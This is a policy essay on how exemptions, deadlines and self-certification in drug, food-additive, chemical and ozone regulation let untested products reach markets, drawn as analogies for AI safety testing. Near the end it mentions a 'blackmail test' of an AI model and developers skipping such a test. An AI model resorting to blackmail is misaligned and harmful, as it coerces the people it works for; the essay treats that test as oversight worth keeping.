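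Labels also took longer to change when studies showed a lack of safety or benefit, an average of 8.3 years compared with 5.7 years when studies led the FDA to approve the drug for children. Only seven drugs were in the slower group, and some failed studies may have been harder to run. But a company that already sells a drug for off-label use in children has little reason to hurry a study that might end those sales.

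### Europe's pediatric plans

The European Union requires companies to deal with pediatric testing before regulators will review a new drug, even one meant for adults. According to *Paediatric medicines*, by the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, companies have needed an agreed paediatric investigation plan since the EU's pediatric regulation took effect in 2007. The plan sets out which studies the company will do, in which age groups and by when. An application for a new medicine is valid only if it includes the results of those studies or a decision by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) granting a waiver or deferral.

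The European rule applies pressure at a better point than PREA's letters do, because a company that wants to sell to adults can't put off planning its studies in children. American companies also have to submit a pediatric study plan during development, but the European rule makes the consequence of not having one especially clear. Neither system guarantees pediatric results before a drug goes on sale. By the end of 2016, companies had agreed to over 1,000 European plans and completed only 131. This suggests that the rule is much better at producing plans than data, although the figures don't give a failure rate, since many of the unfinished plans were recent or covered drugs still in development.

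A new EU law will replace this system. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for pediatric research, reports that the law enters into force on December 23, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028. Its waiver rules take more account of how a drug works. Under the old rules, a company could get a waiver for a lung-cancer drug because children don't get that disease, even if the drug blocked a protein that also drives a childhood tumor.

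Companies will also have to submit their plans earlier, before they start testing safety and effectiveness in adults. They know little about their drugs at that stage, so the law allows a more flexible initial plan that companies can fill in later. Martine Dehlinger-Kremer, who works on pediatric strategy at the drug company UCB, welcomes this flexibility in Clinical Leader's *Navigating The New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation*. The law also replaces EMA's pediatric committee with experts whom other committees can call on when needed. Dehlinger-Kremer expects this to be more efficient, while EPTRI worries that EMA will lose its permanent pediatric expertise.

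### Pregnancy and the dolutegravir scare

No American law requires companies to study new drugs in pregnant women as PREA does for children, although the FDA can order safety studies after approval. Most trials exclude pregnant women, and many drop participants who become pregnant. In 2011, experts reviewed the evidence on the 172 drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2010. They could not determine the risk of birth defects for 168 of the drugs, and they found no data on human pregnancies for 126. They also found that older drugs took an average of 27 years to accumulate enough evidence for a reasonably precise estimate of the risk.

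For example, the FDA approved the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2013 after trials that excluded pregnant women. It suppresses the virus better than the older drug efavirenz and has fewer side effects, and Botswana made it part of standard treatment in 2016. Researchers there were already recording births at major public hospitals. In May 2018 they reported neural tube defects, which are serious malformations of the brain or spine, in four of 426 babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir when they conceived. That is about 0.94%, compared with about 0.12% among women on other HIV drugs.

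| Year of report | Births after conception on dolutegravir | Neural tube defects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% |
| 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% |
| 2020 | 3,591 | 7 | 0.19% |
| 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% |

By 2022 the rate was the same as for other HIV drugs. Excluding the births that raised the alarm, there were six cases in 9,034 births, or 0.07%. The first result was probably a coincidence. At the usual rate, only about one in 500 groups of 426 births would have four or more cases, but researchers look for many defects after exposure to many drugs, so they will see some coincidences like this.

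Nobody could know that in 2018. Regulators in Europe and the United States issued warnings, and some countries limited dolutegravir to men and to women who could not become pregnant or were using reliable contraception. Many other women had to stay on efavirenz. The World Health Organization recommended dolutegravir for everyone in July 2019, after the estimated risk had fallen.

Many more people could have died if the restrictions had lasted. A 2019 model projected that over five years in South Africa, giving all women with HIV dolutegravir rather than efavirenz would prevent 13,700 deaths among women and 57,700 sexual transmissions of the virus. It also projected 4,400 more deaths among children, because it used an early, high estimate of the risk of birth defects. Even with that estimate, dolutegravir would have prevented more deaths than it caused, though many women would reasonably have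 wanted to choose for themselves.

An ordinary trial would not have prevented the scare. At the usual rate, fewer than one neural tube defect would be expected among 400 pregnant women, so a trial of that size could not have ruled out a doubling of the risk. It could have provided better information about doses and common side effects in pregnancy. Detecting a rare birth defect requires data on thousands of births, which researchers could have started collecting as soon as the drug went on sale. Instead, nearly five years after approval, the most important evidence worldwide was four cases among 426 births.

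In June 2023, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines for drug regulators and companies, decided to draft one on pregnant and breastfeeding women, called E21. ICH released the draft, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025), for public comment in May 2025. It encourages companies to plan early for gathering data on pregnancy and advises on when to include pregnant women in trials. EMA has published the comments it received, but the final text isn't expected until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*. Even then it will be a guideline, and American companies will still be able to get a drug approved without a trial in pregnant women.

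### Thalidomide and the case for exclusion

Thalidomide, which people usually cite to defend keeping pregnant women out of trials, harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Most of the mothers were not in a trial but took the drug when it was already on sale, and its makers had never properly tested it in pregnancy. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the medical disasters that led to the rules of the 1970s also happened mainly in ordinary medical practice.

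The United States is a partial exception. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, but the company that hoped to sell it there gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. About 20,000 patients took them, including several hundred pregnant women. The FDA later counted 17 American babies with defects caused by thalidomide, and some of their mothers had obtained it abroad. A rule against including pregnant women in research would have protected some of these children, and so would a rule requiring genuine research, since many of the doctors kept no proper records.

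A careful trial would probably have exposed the danger quickly, because the risk was so large. If thalidomide harmed one in five babies exposed during the critical weeks, a trial with 20 such pregnancies would have had a 93% chance of producing at least two babies with severe defects of a very rare kind. That would have been terrible for those families, though far fewer families would have suffered than actually did. It would still have been wrong to begin with such a trial, since tests on pregnant rabbits could have revealed the danger first.

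The 1977 guideline was therefore right to ask for reproductive studies before women joined trials. There is also a good argument for excluding women from the earliest phases, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Waiting spares fetuses exposure to many drugs that no pregnant woman will ever need to take. This argument no longer applies once a drug is about to go on sale, because pregnant women will then take it whether or not anyone has studied it. The choice at that point is between exposing a few hundred women under close observation and exposing many more without it.

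### How AI models differ from medicines

Patients often need a medicine immediately. A doctor with a seriously ill newborn may have to choose between an untested drug and no treatment, and taking the drug off the market would leave the newborn with no treatment. This is the best justification for PREA's deferrals, but it rarely applies to AI models. If a developer delays a new model by three months to finish a safety test, most customers can keep using the old one.

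Off-label prescribing also limits what the FDA can achieve. The agency can refuse to approve a drug for children, but once the drug is on sale for adults, it can't stop doctors from giving it to children. An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers has more control, because it can withhold the model from everyone until the test is complete, or offer it only to a small group of users. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights.

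The children and pregnant women whom the rules protected from research also took the untested drugs. Pediatricians and women's health groups therefore had a strong reason to campaign for more testing, and they won many of the changes described above. A welfare limit on AI testing would protect the model, but an untested model would mainly endanger the public. People who campaign for the model's welfare would therefore have much less reason to ask for the missing test.

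## Food ingredients and industrial chemicals in the United States: how untested products reached the market

A company can often decide for itself that a new food ingredient is exempt from FDA approval, and it doesn't have to tell the agency. By contrast, a company that wants to skip testing a new drug in children has to convince the FDA that it qualifies for a waiver. Until 2016, a company could also start producing a new industrial chemical if the government's review led to no action within 90 days.

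### The exemption for familiar ingredients

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires companies to get the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food. As *Whose Burden Is It Anyway* recounts, legislators saw no point in reviewing salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, which people had eaten for centuries. The law therefore exempts any substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts for its intended use.

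On paper, the exemption does not lower the standard of safety. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, explains that a GRAS ingredient needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as an additive needs for approval. The safety data must also be public, and experts must generally accept them. A novel ingredient known only to its maker can hardly meet that last condition.

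The FDA has interpreted the law as letting companies decide for themselves whether an ingredient is GRAS. At first, companies routinely asked the agency for an opinion anyway. Then research linked cyclamate, a sweetener on the GRAS list, to cancer in rodents, and President Nixon ordered a review of the whole list. According to *Secret Ingredients*, a history of the system, the FDA also began ruling on new GRAS petitions in the early 1970s, after inviting public comment. In 1997, short of staff, the FDA proposed replacing those rulings with a simpler system of voluntary notices.

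Under this system, a company may send the FDA a notice explaining why it considers an ingredient safe. The agency has analyzed the results of the 1,215 notices completed between 1998 and March 2025.

| FDA's response | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 961 | 79% |
| Stopped evaluating at the company's request | 231 | 19% |
| Insufficient basis for calling the ingredient GRAS | 23 | 2% |

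In a "no questions" letter, the FDA expressly states that it has made no determination of its own, so the letter is not an approval. The middle row is more worrying, because a company can withdraw its notice after the FDA's scientists raise concerns and still sell the ingredient. Some companies presumably withdraw to collect more data and try again, so not all 231 ingredients were doubtful.

### Who makes the safety decision

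*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who had judged the ingredients safe in each of the 451 notices that companies submitted between 1997 and 2012. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) did the same for 403 notices from 2015 to 2020.

| Who judged the ingredient safe | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel chosen by the maker or its consultant | 64% | 57% |
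| Employee of the maker | 22% | 30% |
| Employee of a consulting firm | 13% | 13% |

Neltner and colleagues found no notice that relied on a standing panel chosen by an independent third party, the arrangement they considered least open to conflicts of interest outside the FDA. The same people also served on many of the panels. In the first period, one person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 included at least one of the ten busiest experts. In the second period, seven people held 46% of the seats.

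These figures measure conflicts of interest, but not whether the resulting decisions were wrong. Neltner and colleagues acknowledge that employees and consultants may act with great integrity, or believe that a company would never risk its reputation by selling something unsafe. Several of the researchers worked for groups that wanted stricter rules, but the notices are public, so anyone can check the counts.

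A company that chooses its own panel can bias the result even if every member is honest. Suppose that 30 of 100 qualified experts think the evidence for an ingredient is good enough and 70 do not. Experts clearly do not generally recognize this ingredient as safe, and a random panel of three would have only about a 2.5% chance of approving it unanimously. But a company that knows the experts' views can easily find three who sincerely approve of it. An AI developer could bias a decision in the same way if it chose the philosophers who decide whether a safety test is too cruel.

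FDA guidance on choosing panels advises companies to avoid members with financial conflicts and to assemble a new panel for each ingredient. Matouskova and colleagues compared panels from before and after the 2017 draft and found no sign that it had made a difference. The guidance was not yet final during the years they studied, but even the final version isn't binding.

### Ingredients the FDA never heard about

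The notices cover only companies that chose to contact the FDA. Companies can also declare substances GRAS without notifying the agency, which makes those substances hard to count. In 2011, researchers estimated that there were about 1,000 of them. The FDA treats that as a minimum and now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000. *Broken GRAS*, by Maffini and Neltner, cites an earlier FDA estimate that companies add only 18 a year. At that rate it would take more than a century to reach 2,000, the midpoint of the FDA's current range, so at least one of the estimates is probably far off.

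Campaign groups have tried to identify some of the food chemicals sold without notice to the FDA. The Natural Resources Defense Council searched company websites, trade journals and public records and found 275 apparent cases from 56 companies. *Secret GRAS*, an analysis by the Environmental Working Group, lists 111. Searches like these miss any chemical that a company doesn't advertise.

Flavorings are a separate case. A panel run by the industry's own association, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, judges whether they are generally recognized as safe (GRAS) and reports its decisions to the FDA, so the agency at least knows what they are. The FDA counts 1,740 flavorings on the market on this basis without an FDA regulation authorizing them.

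If the unreported ingredients are much like the reported ones, as the FDA assumes in its analysis, about a fifth of them, or about 400 of 2,000, would fail to get a "no questions" letter. The true number could be lower, since some withdrawn notices only need more data, or higher, because a company with weak evidence has more reason not to report an ingredient.

Some companies have not made the decision that the exemption requires. In 2010, following reports that young people had been seriously injured or had died after drinking alcoholic drinks with added caffeine, the FDA asked four manufacturers whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS. Neltner and colleagues report that none of them had. One company submitted a notice a year later, which the FDA found insufficient. All four appear to have since removed the caffeine. Companies can sell their products without contacting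 the FDA whether or not they have done this work, so the agency could not tell which companies had done it until it asked.

In the spring of 2022, Daily Harvest, a company that delivers frozen meals, sold a lentil and leek dish containing tara flour, which comes from the seeds of a South American tree. It distributed about 28,000 packages before recalling the dish on June 17. The FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) records 393 reports of illness, many involving the liver or gallbladder, and 133 hospitalizations. Nobody died. The company identified tara flour as a possible cause.

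In May 2024, nearly two years after the recall, the agency concluded that too little was known about tara flour to consider it GRAS. But it also said it had found no evidence that the flour caused the illnesses (FDA, 2024). The case shows that the FDA assessed the flour's status only after hundreds of people had reported getting sick, not that the exemption let a poison into the food supply. If the law had required approval first, someone would have noticed the lack of data before anyone ate the dish.

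### The industry's defense

Companies argue that their safety reviews are more rigorous than critics suggest. A defender quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* pointed out that companies evaluate an ingredient themselves before sending it to an expert panel. He added that critics should be pleased that the busiest panelist was a former editor of a leading toxicology journal. Neltner and colleagues accept that repeated service may make panelists better at the job, but the objection that the company chose them still stands.

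The system also has practical advantages. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) notes that it lets companies introduce novel ingredients without waiting for approval. It also spares the FDA much work on ingredients that pose little risk. IFT's *The Future of GRAS*, an article in a food technologists' magazine, argues that press coverage of a critical government report overlooked its comments on the usefulness of the GRAS concept. That report, GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), came from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. It recommended strengthening oversight of the system rather than abolishing it.

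The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) explains that it is often difficult to trace an illness to a particular additive, especially if the illness takes years to develop. An ingredient that made people sick within hours would probably be caught, but one that slightly raised the risk of kidney disease might never be. That Americans eat thousands of GRAS ingredients every day without obvious harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A defender could also point out that the FDA has formally rejected only 2% of the notices it has completed.

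The industry's strongest argument is that vinegar doesn't need a government review. This supports an exemption for ingredients with a long history of use, as Congress intended, but it doesn't justify letting the seller of a new chemical decide whether the exemption applies. Under the Animal Rule for drugs, FDA officials decide whether a human trial would be unethical, even though companies know far more about their own products.

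### The proposal to make notices mandatory

On March 10, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore rules that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway," as quoted by Mondaq. The agency published a proposal on August 11, 2026, and invited public comments until December 9 (FDA, 2026), so the rule is not yet final.

The proposal would require companies to notify the FDA of new GRAS uses, with seven exceptions. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), the FDA would have 180 days to evaluate a notice and could extend that by 90 days twice. Companies could start selling the ingredient before sending the notice and keep selling it during the review. FDA officials confirmed at a webinar in October that GRAS ingredients would remain exempt from premarket approval, according to Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight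 gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

The penalty for sending no notice is also weak. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026) explains that the ingredient would not automatically become unlawful. The FDA would merely consider the missing notice when choosing which ingredients already on sale to review, and it would first have to discover that the ingredient exists.

For ingredients already on the market, companies would have a year to file a short form that identifies the substance and its uses but includes no safety data. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) warn that this could encourage companies to rush new ingredients onto the market to qualify for the short form. They also object that companies could keep some safety data confidential, which is strange for an exemption that depends on public data.

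The proposal would still be an improvement. The FDA would learn about many ingredients it has never heard of, and a company that withdrew its notice would no longer meet its obligation. The agency puts the cost at about $10.5 million a year, which is small for an industry this size. But companies would still decide for themselves whether their ingredients are exempt, and the FDA would have to catch any mistakes afterwards.

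The FDA may have stopped there because it doubted its legal powers. In 2016 it wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require even notices, and it now has to defend the opposite view. Ronholm and Hansen cite a legal analysis concluding that the agency could require review before sale. Congress could settle the question, but in August no bill on it had support from both parties. Even if the FDA issued a final rule in June 2027 and nobody blocked it in court, companies would have until early 2029 to comply.

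According to CSPI (2026), a consumer group, New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for ingredients that bypassed the FDA's formal review. In August the bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

### The 90-day clock for new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, or TSCA, covers industrial chemicals such as solvents and flame retardants. It required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days for good reason. If the agency took no action by the deadline, the company could start production without anyone having found the chemical safe.

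Companies could exempt their own food ingredients from review, but TSCA did not let them do the same for industrial chemicals. Even so, the reviewers had little test data. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) reports that 67% of the notices sent to the EPA contained no test data and 85% contained no health data. Fewer than 5% had data on harm to wildlife.

The law was largely responsible. It prevented the EPA from requiring a basic set of tests with every notice, and companies had to submit only information they already had or could reasonably obtain. A company had to disclose any problem its tests found, but had no results to disclose if it didn't test. GAO observed in 2005 that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily.

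To order tests, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce a lot of it and many people could be exposed. It then had to write a formal rule. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that such rules could take three to five years to finish, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to comply. The EPA could also hold up a new chemical until it received data, but only if it had grounds for concern about risk or exposure. For a chemical made in small amounts, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require data.

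EPA relied partly on computer models, which predicted a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure. EPA officials argued that the models erred on the side of caution and flagged many chemicals that turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable defense of using the models to choose what to test. But in 1994 GAO described the predictions' results as mixed, and many long-term effects had no good models.

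If the EPA missed a danger, it had little chance of correcting the mistake later. Once a chemical was in use, the agency could restrict it only after showing that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the asbestos ban that the agency had spent about ten years preparing. By 2006, according to GAO, the EPA had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in three decades.

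In 1994 GAO also found that the EPA was reviewing new chemicals on time. The 90-day deadline was easy to meet because the EPA had hardly any data to review and no duty to reach a conclusion.

### Reviews after the 2016 amendment

In 2016 Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA. A company may now make a new chemical only after the EPA has reached a formal conclusion about its risks. If the agency lacks the information to judge them, it must restrict or forbid production until it gets that information. It can also order tests without writing a rule each time. If it misses the 90-day deadline for a review, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but it must still finish the review before the company can start production.

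The amendment requires less than REACH, which makes companies file specified safety data before selling a chemical. An American company can still submit a notice without running any new tests, and the EPA can still rely heavily on models. But a lack of data, which used to make a chemical harder to stop, is now a reason to hold it back.

Reviews have become much slower. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. The program has a heavy workload, receiving more than 2,600 notices in a single fiscal year (GAO, 2025).

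In January 2025 GAO published the views of 19 manufacturers that had been through the process, a sample too small to represent the whole industry. Manufacturing Dive reports that one company did not know what information to send because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. Others wanted a clearer timetable, better communication and more reviewers.

Delay can also harm the public. A new solvent may be safer than the one it would replace, and workers go on breathing the old one while the EPA reviews the new one. This is a good reason to hire reviewers and update the guidance, but a poor reason to go back to the old default, because nobody knows whether the new solvent is safer until someone has reviewed it.

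The old and new review times are not really comparable, since the EPA could once finish a review by doing nothing. Suppose an agency receives 300 notices every three months but has enough staff to review only 200 properly. The table shows what happens under each rule if nothing else changes.

| Time since the start | Old rule: products on sale unreviewed | New rule: products waiting | New rule: wait before a review starts |
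|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 | 100 | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 200 | 200 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 400 | 400 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 800 | 800 | 12 months |

The agency is equally short of staff in both cases. Under the old rule, it appears to meet every deadline, but after two years the public has unknowingly been exposed to 800 unreviewed products. Under the new rule, companies face a year's delay and know whom to blame. They are well placed to press for a solution, as the manufacturers did by asking the EPA for more reviewers.

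### Who decides, and what silence means

A food company can sell an ingredient without notifying the FDA, and a chemical company could once start production if it heard nothing from the EPA. In both cases, the law let the company proceed as if someone had checked the product. The 2016 amendment changed that for chemicals, but the FDA's proposal would not change it for food, because a company could send its notice and keep selling whether or not the agency replied.

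Either gap would have helped the company in the opening example. Under a rule like the GRAS exemption, its managers could decide for themselves that the blackmail test was too cruel, perhaps after consulting three philosophers they had chosen, and release the model without telling anyone. Requiring them to notify a regulator would help only if they had to wait for its answer. Under a rule like the old TSCA, they could release the model as soon as the regulator's review period ended.

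Requiring an answer gives the regulator considerable power. An agency that disliked a company, or was badly run, could keep a product off the market indefinitely by never reaching a decision. Refunding a fee is a weak deterrent when the delay costs the company millions, so companies also need to be able to ask a court to order a decision. The court should set a date for the agency to decide and leave the product off the market until it does. The same choice arises with OpenAI's proposed deadline rule for AI releases.

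## Exemptions with an end date: methyl bromide and restricted substances in electronics

Some environmental laws put an end date, or sunset, on their exemptions, so they lapse unless someone renews them. By contrast, a food ingredient that its American maker has declared safe can stay on sale until the FDA questions it.

Methyl bromide is a good test of how much an end date matters, because the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, exempts two groups of uses under opposite rules. The gas kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers inject it into soil before planting, and exporters fumigate logs, grain and fruit with it. It is also poisonous to people and destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The treaty required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for exempt uses.

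### Critical uses: a new application every year

A country whose farmers cannot manage without methyl bromide can apply for a critical-use exemption. The criteria are in the Montreal Protocol's *Decision IX/6*. The country must determine that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. It must also determine that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits their crops and is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, it may produce or import the gas only if three further conditions hold:

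- Users have taken all feasible steps to reduce how much they need and how much escapes.
- Existing stocks cannot supply enough.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

To meet the last condition, developed countries must show that they have research programs. Otherwise, growers who never looked for an alternative could truthfully report every year that they knew of none.

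Each application is for a specific number of tonnes for one use in one year. An international committee of experts checks whether alternatives exist and whether the three conditions hold, but under the decision the applicant makes the judgment about market disruption. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, and it can send the application back with questions. All the countries in the treaty then decide at their annual meeting.

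The committee's parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, publishes the results in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 applications for a total of 18,700 tonnes and received 16,050, so the ban was lenient at first. Later applicants sometimes received much less than they requested. Argentina, for example, asked for 245 tonnes for 2015 and received 134.

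Only one exemption remained for 2025, which allowed Canada to use 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate the soil of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. According to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXVI/8*, Canada had promised not to apply for 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no one applied this year and describes the phase-out of these uses as complete.

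The totals declined more smoothly than the amounts for individual countries. Canada received 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, and Australia received about 29 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2023. Canada said that the provincial government would not allow the main alternative fumigants because it was worried about groundwater, and that growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. The yearly review required Canada to keep explaining why it needed the exemption, but for years it did not reduce the amount.

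The fall in approved tonnages also overstates how fast farmers switched, because some could use old stock. American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in 2004. Some use may also be illegal or unreported. Researchers have detected unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year from China. If much of that comes from farms, the ban has been considerably less successful than the official figures suggest.

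### Quarantine and pre-shipment: no application at all

When countries agreed to limit methyl bromide, they exempted quarantine and pre-shipment treatments. Quarantine treatments are meant to keep dangerous pests out of places they have not reached, while pre-shipment treatments help exports meet official requirements about more ordinary pests. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* specify that a country's controlled total "shall not include the amounts used" for these purposes. *Health risks in international container and bulk cargo transport* explains the exemption as a compromise between two equally binding treaties, each addressing an important environmental problem.

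This exemption has no cap, end date or yearly review. Countries must report how much of the gas they use, but they do not have to show that they need it. In 2022 they agreed only to invite one another to submit voluntary lists of the pests and goods they use it for (Ozone Secretariat, 2023).

The table compares the two exemptions, in tonnes.

| Year | Critical uses, approved | Quarantine and pre-shipment, reported |
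|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | about 11,600 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 12,207 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | about 10,000 |
| 2015 | 745 | about 10,000 |
| 2021 | 70 | 10,401 |
| 2022 | 44 | 8,126 |
| 2023 | 53 | 7,968 |
| 2024 | 4 | 8,003 |

The quarantine figure for 2005 is the average for 2002 to 2007, from data published by the Ozone Secretariat. The figures for 2011 and 2015 are amounts the Secretariat described as typical for a year.

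In 2005, users with critical-use exemptions reported using about 11,500 of the 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide approved, very close to average quarantine and pre-shipment use at the time. By 2024, critical use had almost disappeared, while quarantine and pre-shipment use had fallen by about 30%.

Continued use of methyl bromide exposes people who live near fumigation sites. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston (2026) found in *Exceptional use* that the chemical was still in use in 36 of California's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022. Monitors near a Long Beach school close to fumigation facilities measured an average of 2.1 parts per billion, about twice the safety threshold.

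### How much of the difference comes from the rules

Part of the difference comes from how the fumigant is used. A strawberry grower with a less effective fumigant loses part of a crop, but a quarantine treatment that misses a few beetles can let a new pest into a country. An exporter also can't switch treatments alone, because the importing country decides what it will accept. India, for instance, requires Uruguay to fumigate its logs with methyl bromide before shipping them. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects many countries to need the gas for certain quarantine pests for a long time.

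But the rules matter too, and the best evidence is a use that falls under different exemptions in different countries. The United States is the only country that counts soil fumigation for nursery crops as a quarantine or pre-shipment use. Elsewhere, including at the strawberry nursery in Canada, growers needed a critical-use exemption for it, and they have now stopped. American nurseries reportedly used up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009, more than all the critical-use exemptions worldwide for 2012. Their use seems to have fallen since, but the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has no accurate figures. American growers might have had good reasons to continue, but no outside committee has examined those reasons because the growers never had to apply.

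New Zealand's experience suggests that quarantine uses can also fall quickly under pressure. Its reported quarantine use of methyl bromide dropped from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 tonnes in 2022, and was 26 tonnes in 2024. Exporters switched to phosphine, another fumigant, for logs in ships' holds, and stripped the bark that shelters insects from other logs. Strict national limits on methyl bromide in the air pushed companies to capture the gas after use, which doubled the cost of fumigation and made removing bark competitive. However, part of the fall reflects a change in where logs are treated, because some are now fumigated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

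China made a similar change in how it treats wooden packaging, and now relies mainly on heat. It used about 300 tonnes of methyl bromide a year for this from 2012 to 2014, but only 2 tonnes in 2023.

The expert committee has estimated that existing alternatives could replace 30% to 40% of quarantine and pre-shipment use, or 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year when the total was about 10,000. A country would have had trouble justifying that part under the critical-use criteria, so it is reasonable to attribute at least a third of the remaining use to the lack of review. The share could be higher, since a duty to do research might have produced more alternatives by now. Nobody can say how much higher, because much of the rest depends on what importing countries would accept.

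Commercial decisions may soon reduce the supply anyway. The only American producer has reported that it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026. The United States and India together account for over three-quarters of world production.

### Lead in electronics: an exemption that outlived its end date

Exemptions from RoHS, the EU's rules on hazardous substances in electronics, have end dates but can continue long after those dates have passed. RoHS restricts ten substances, including lead, mercury and cadmium. *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011) allows a manufacturer to get an exemption for a particular application if replacing the substance is impracticable, if the substitutes are unreliable, or if replacing it would probably do more harm than good overall. The exemption must not weaken the protection that REACH provides.

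An exemption lasts up to five years for most equipment and up to seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments. Manufacturers must apply for renewal at least 18 months before the exemption ends, and the European Commission is supposed to decide at least six months before, unless special circumstances justify a different deadline. If the Commission hasn't decided, the exemption stays in force until it does. If it refuses renewal, manufacturers get another 12 to 18 months to adapt.

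According to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, a company that wants a new exemption must make its equipment comply with the restrictions until the Commission grants one. The company therefore loses sales while it waits for a decision, whereas existing users can carry on as before.

One RoHS exemption lets manufacturers add lead to aluminium to make it easier to cut and drill. The dates below come from the final decision on the exemption, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025).

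| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2019 and January 2020 | Industry applies for renewal |
| October 2020 | The Commission starts a technical study |
| May 18, 2021 | The exemption's nominal end date |
| February 2022 | The study finishes |
| September 8, 2025 | The Commission refuses renewal for most equipment and allows 18 more months |
| March 2027 or later | The exemption ends |

The exemption will have run for almost six years past its end date, longer than the maximum term the law allows for a new exemption. The application deadline also seems to have been flexible. Applications were due by November 18, 2019, 18 months before the end date, but the Commission treated both as on time even though the first arrived on December 2.

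A 2016 review had already found manufacturers switching to lead-free aluminium, so the Commission did not need six years to learn that they could do without the lead. Later assessments found reliable substitutes for most kinds of equipment. Gas valves in household appliances were the only application they found that still lacked one. But the Commission chose to decide on lead in aluminium, steel and copper together, and a second study, on equipment whose exemptions expired later, took until April 2024.

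If the Commission had decided on time, its stricter conditions on the exemptions it did renew could also have applied years earlier. For aluminium cast from scrap, for example, it lowered the lead limit from 0.4% to 0.3%. It also excluded most consumer products with parts small enough for a child to put in their mouth, unless the manufacturer can show that they release very little lead.

According to the European Commission, another exemption, 7(c)-II, continued past its end date of July 21, 2016, for the same reason. Manufacturers know the rule well. *Exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), a factsheet from the German industry association ZVEI, explains that an exemption stays valid past its deadline until the Commission decides on the renewal. The Commission says a decision takes 18 to 24 months. A company that applies on the last permitted day should therefore expect an answer between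 the end date and six months after it, even if nothing goes wrong.

### What makes a sunset bind

The three exemptions differ in four ways that affect whether they end.

| | Critical uses | Quarantine and pre-shipment | RoHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on quantity | Tonnes per country and use | None | Only on concentration |
| Who must justify it | The country, every year | Nobody | Industry, at each renewal |
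| Outside review | Expert committee | None for individual uses | Technical consultants |
| If nobody decides in time | It ends | It continues | It continues |

The last row probably matters most, because it determines who suffers from a delay. Each critical-use exemption covers a single year. If the countries had failed to agree on one for 2025, the Canadian nursery's allowance would have been zero, so Canada had a strong reason to submit good evidence promptly. Under RoHS, by contrast, a manufacturer can benefit from an application even if it is certain to fail.

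Suppose a manufacturer saves €1 million a year by using a leaded alloy and knows that the Commission will refuse to renew the exemption. If the exemption ended on its scheduled date even with a renewal application pending, applying would be worthless. The next table shows how much the application is worth under the RoHS rule.

| When the Commission refuses | Extra time after the end date | Value |
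|---|---|---|
| Six months before the end date, as the directive intends | 6 to 12 months | €0.5 million to €1 million |
| 18 to 24 months after an application on the last permitted day | 12 to 24 months | €1 million to €2 million |
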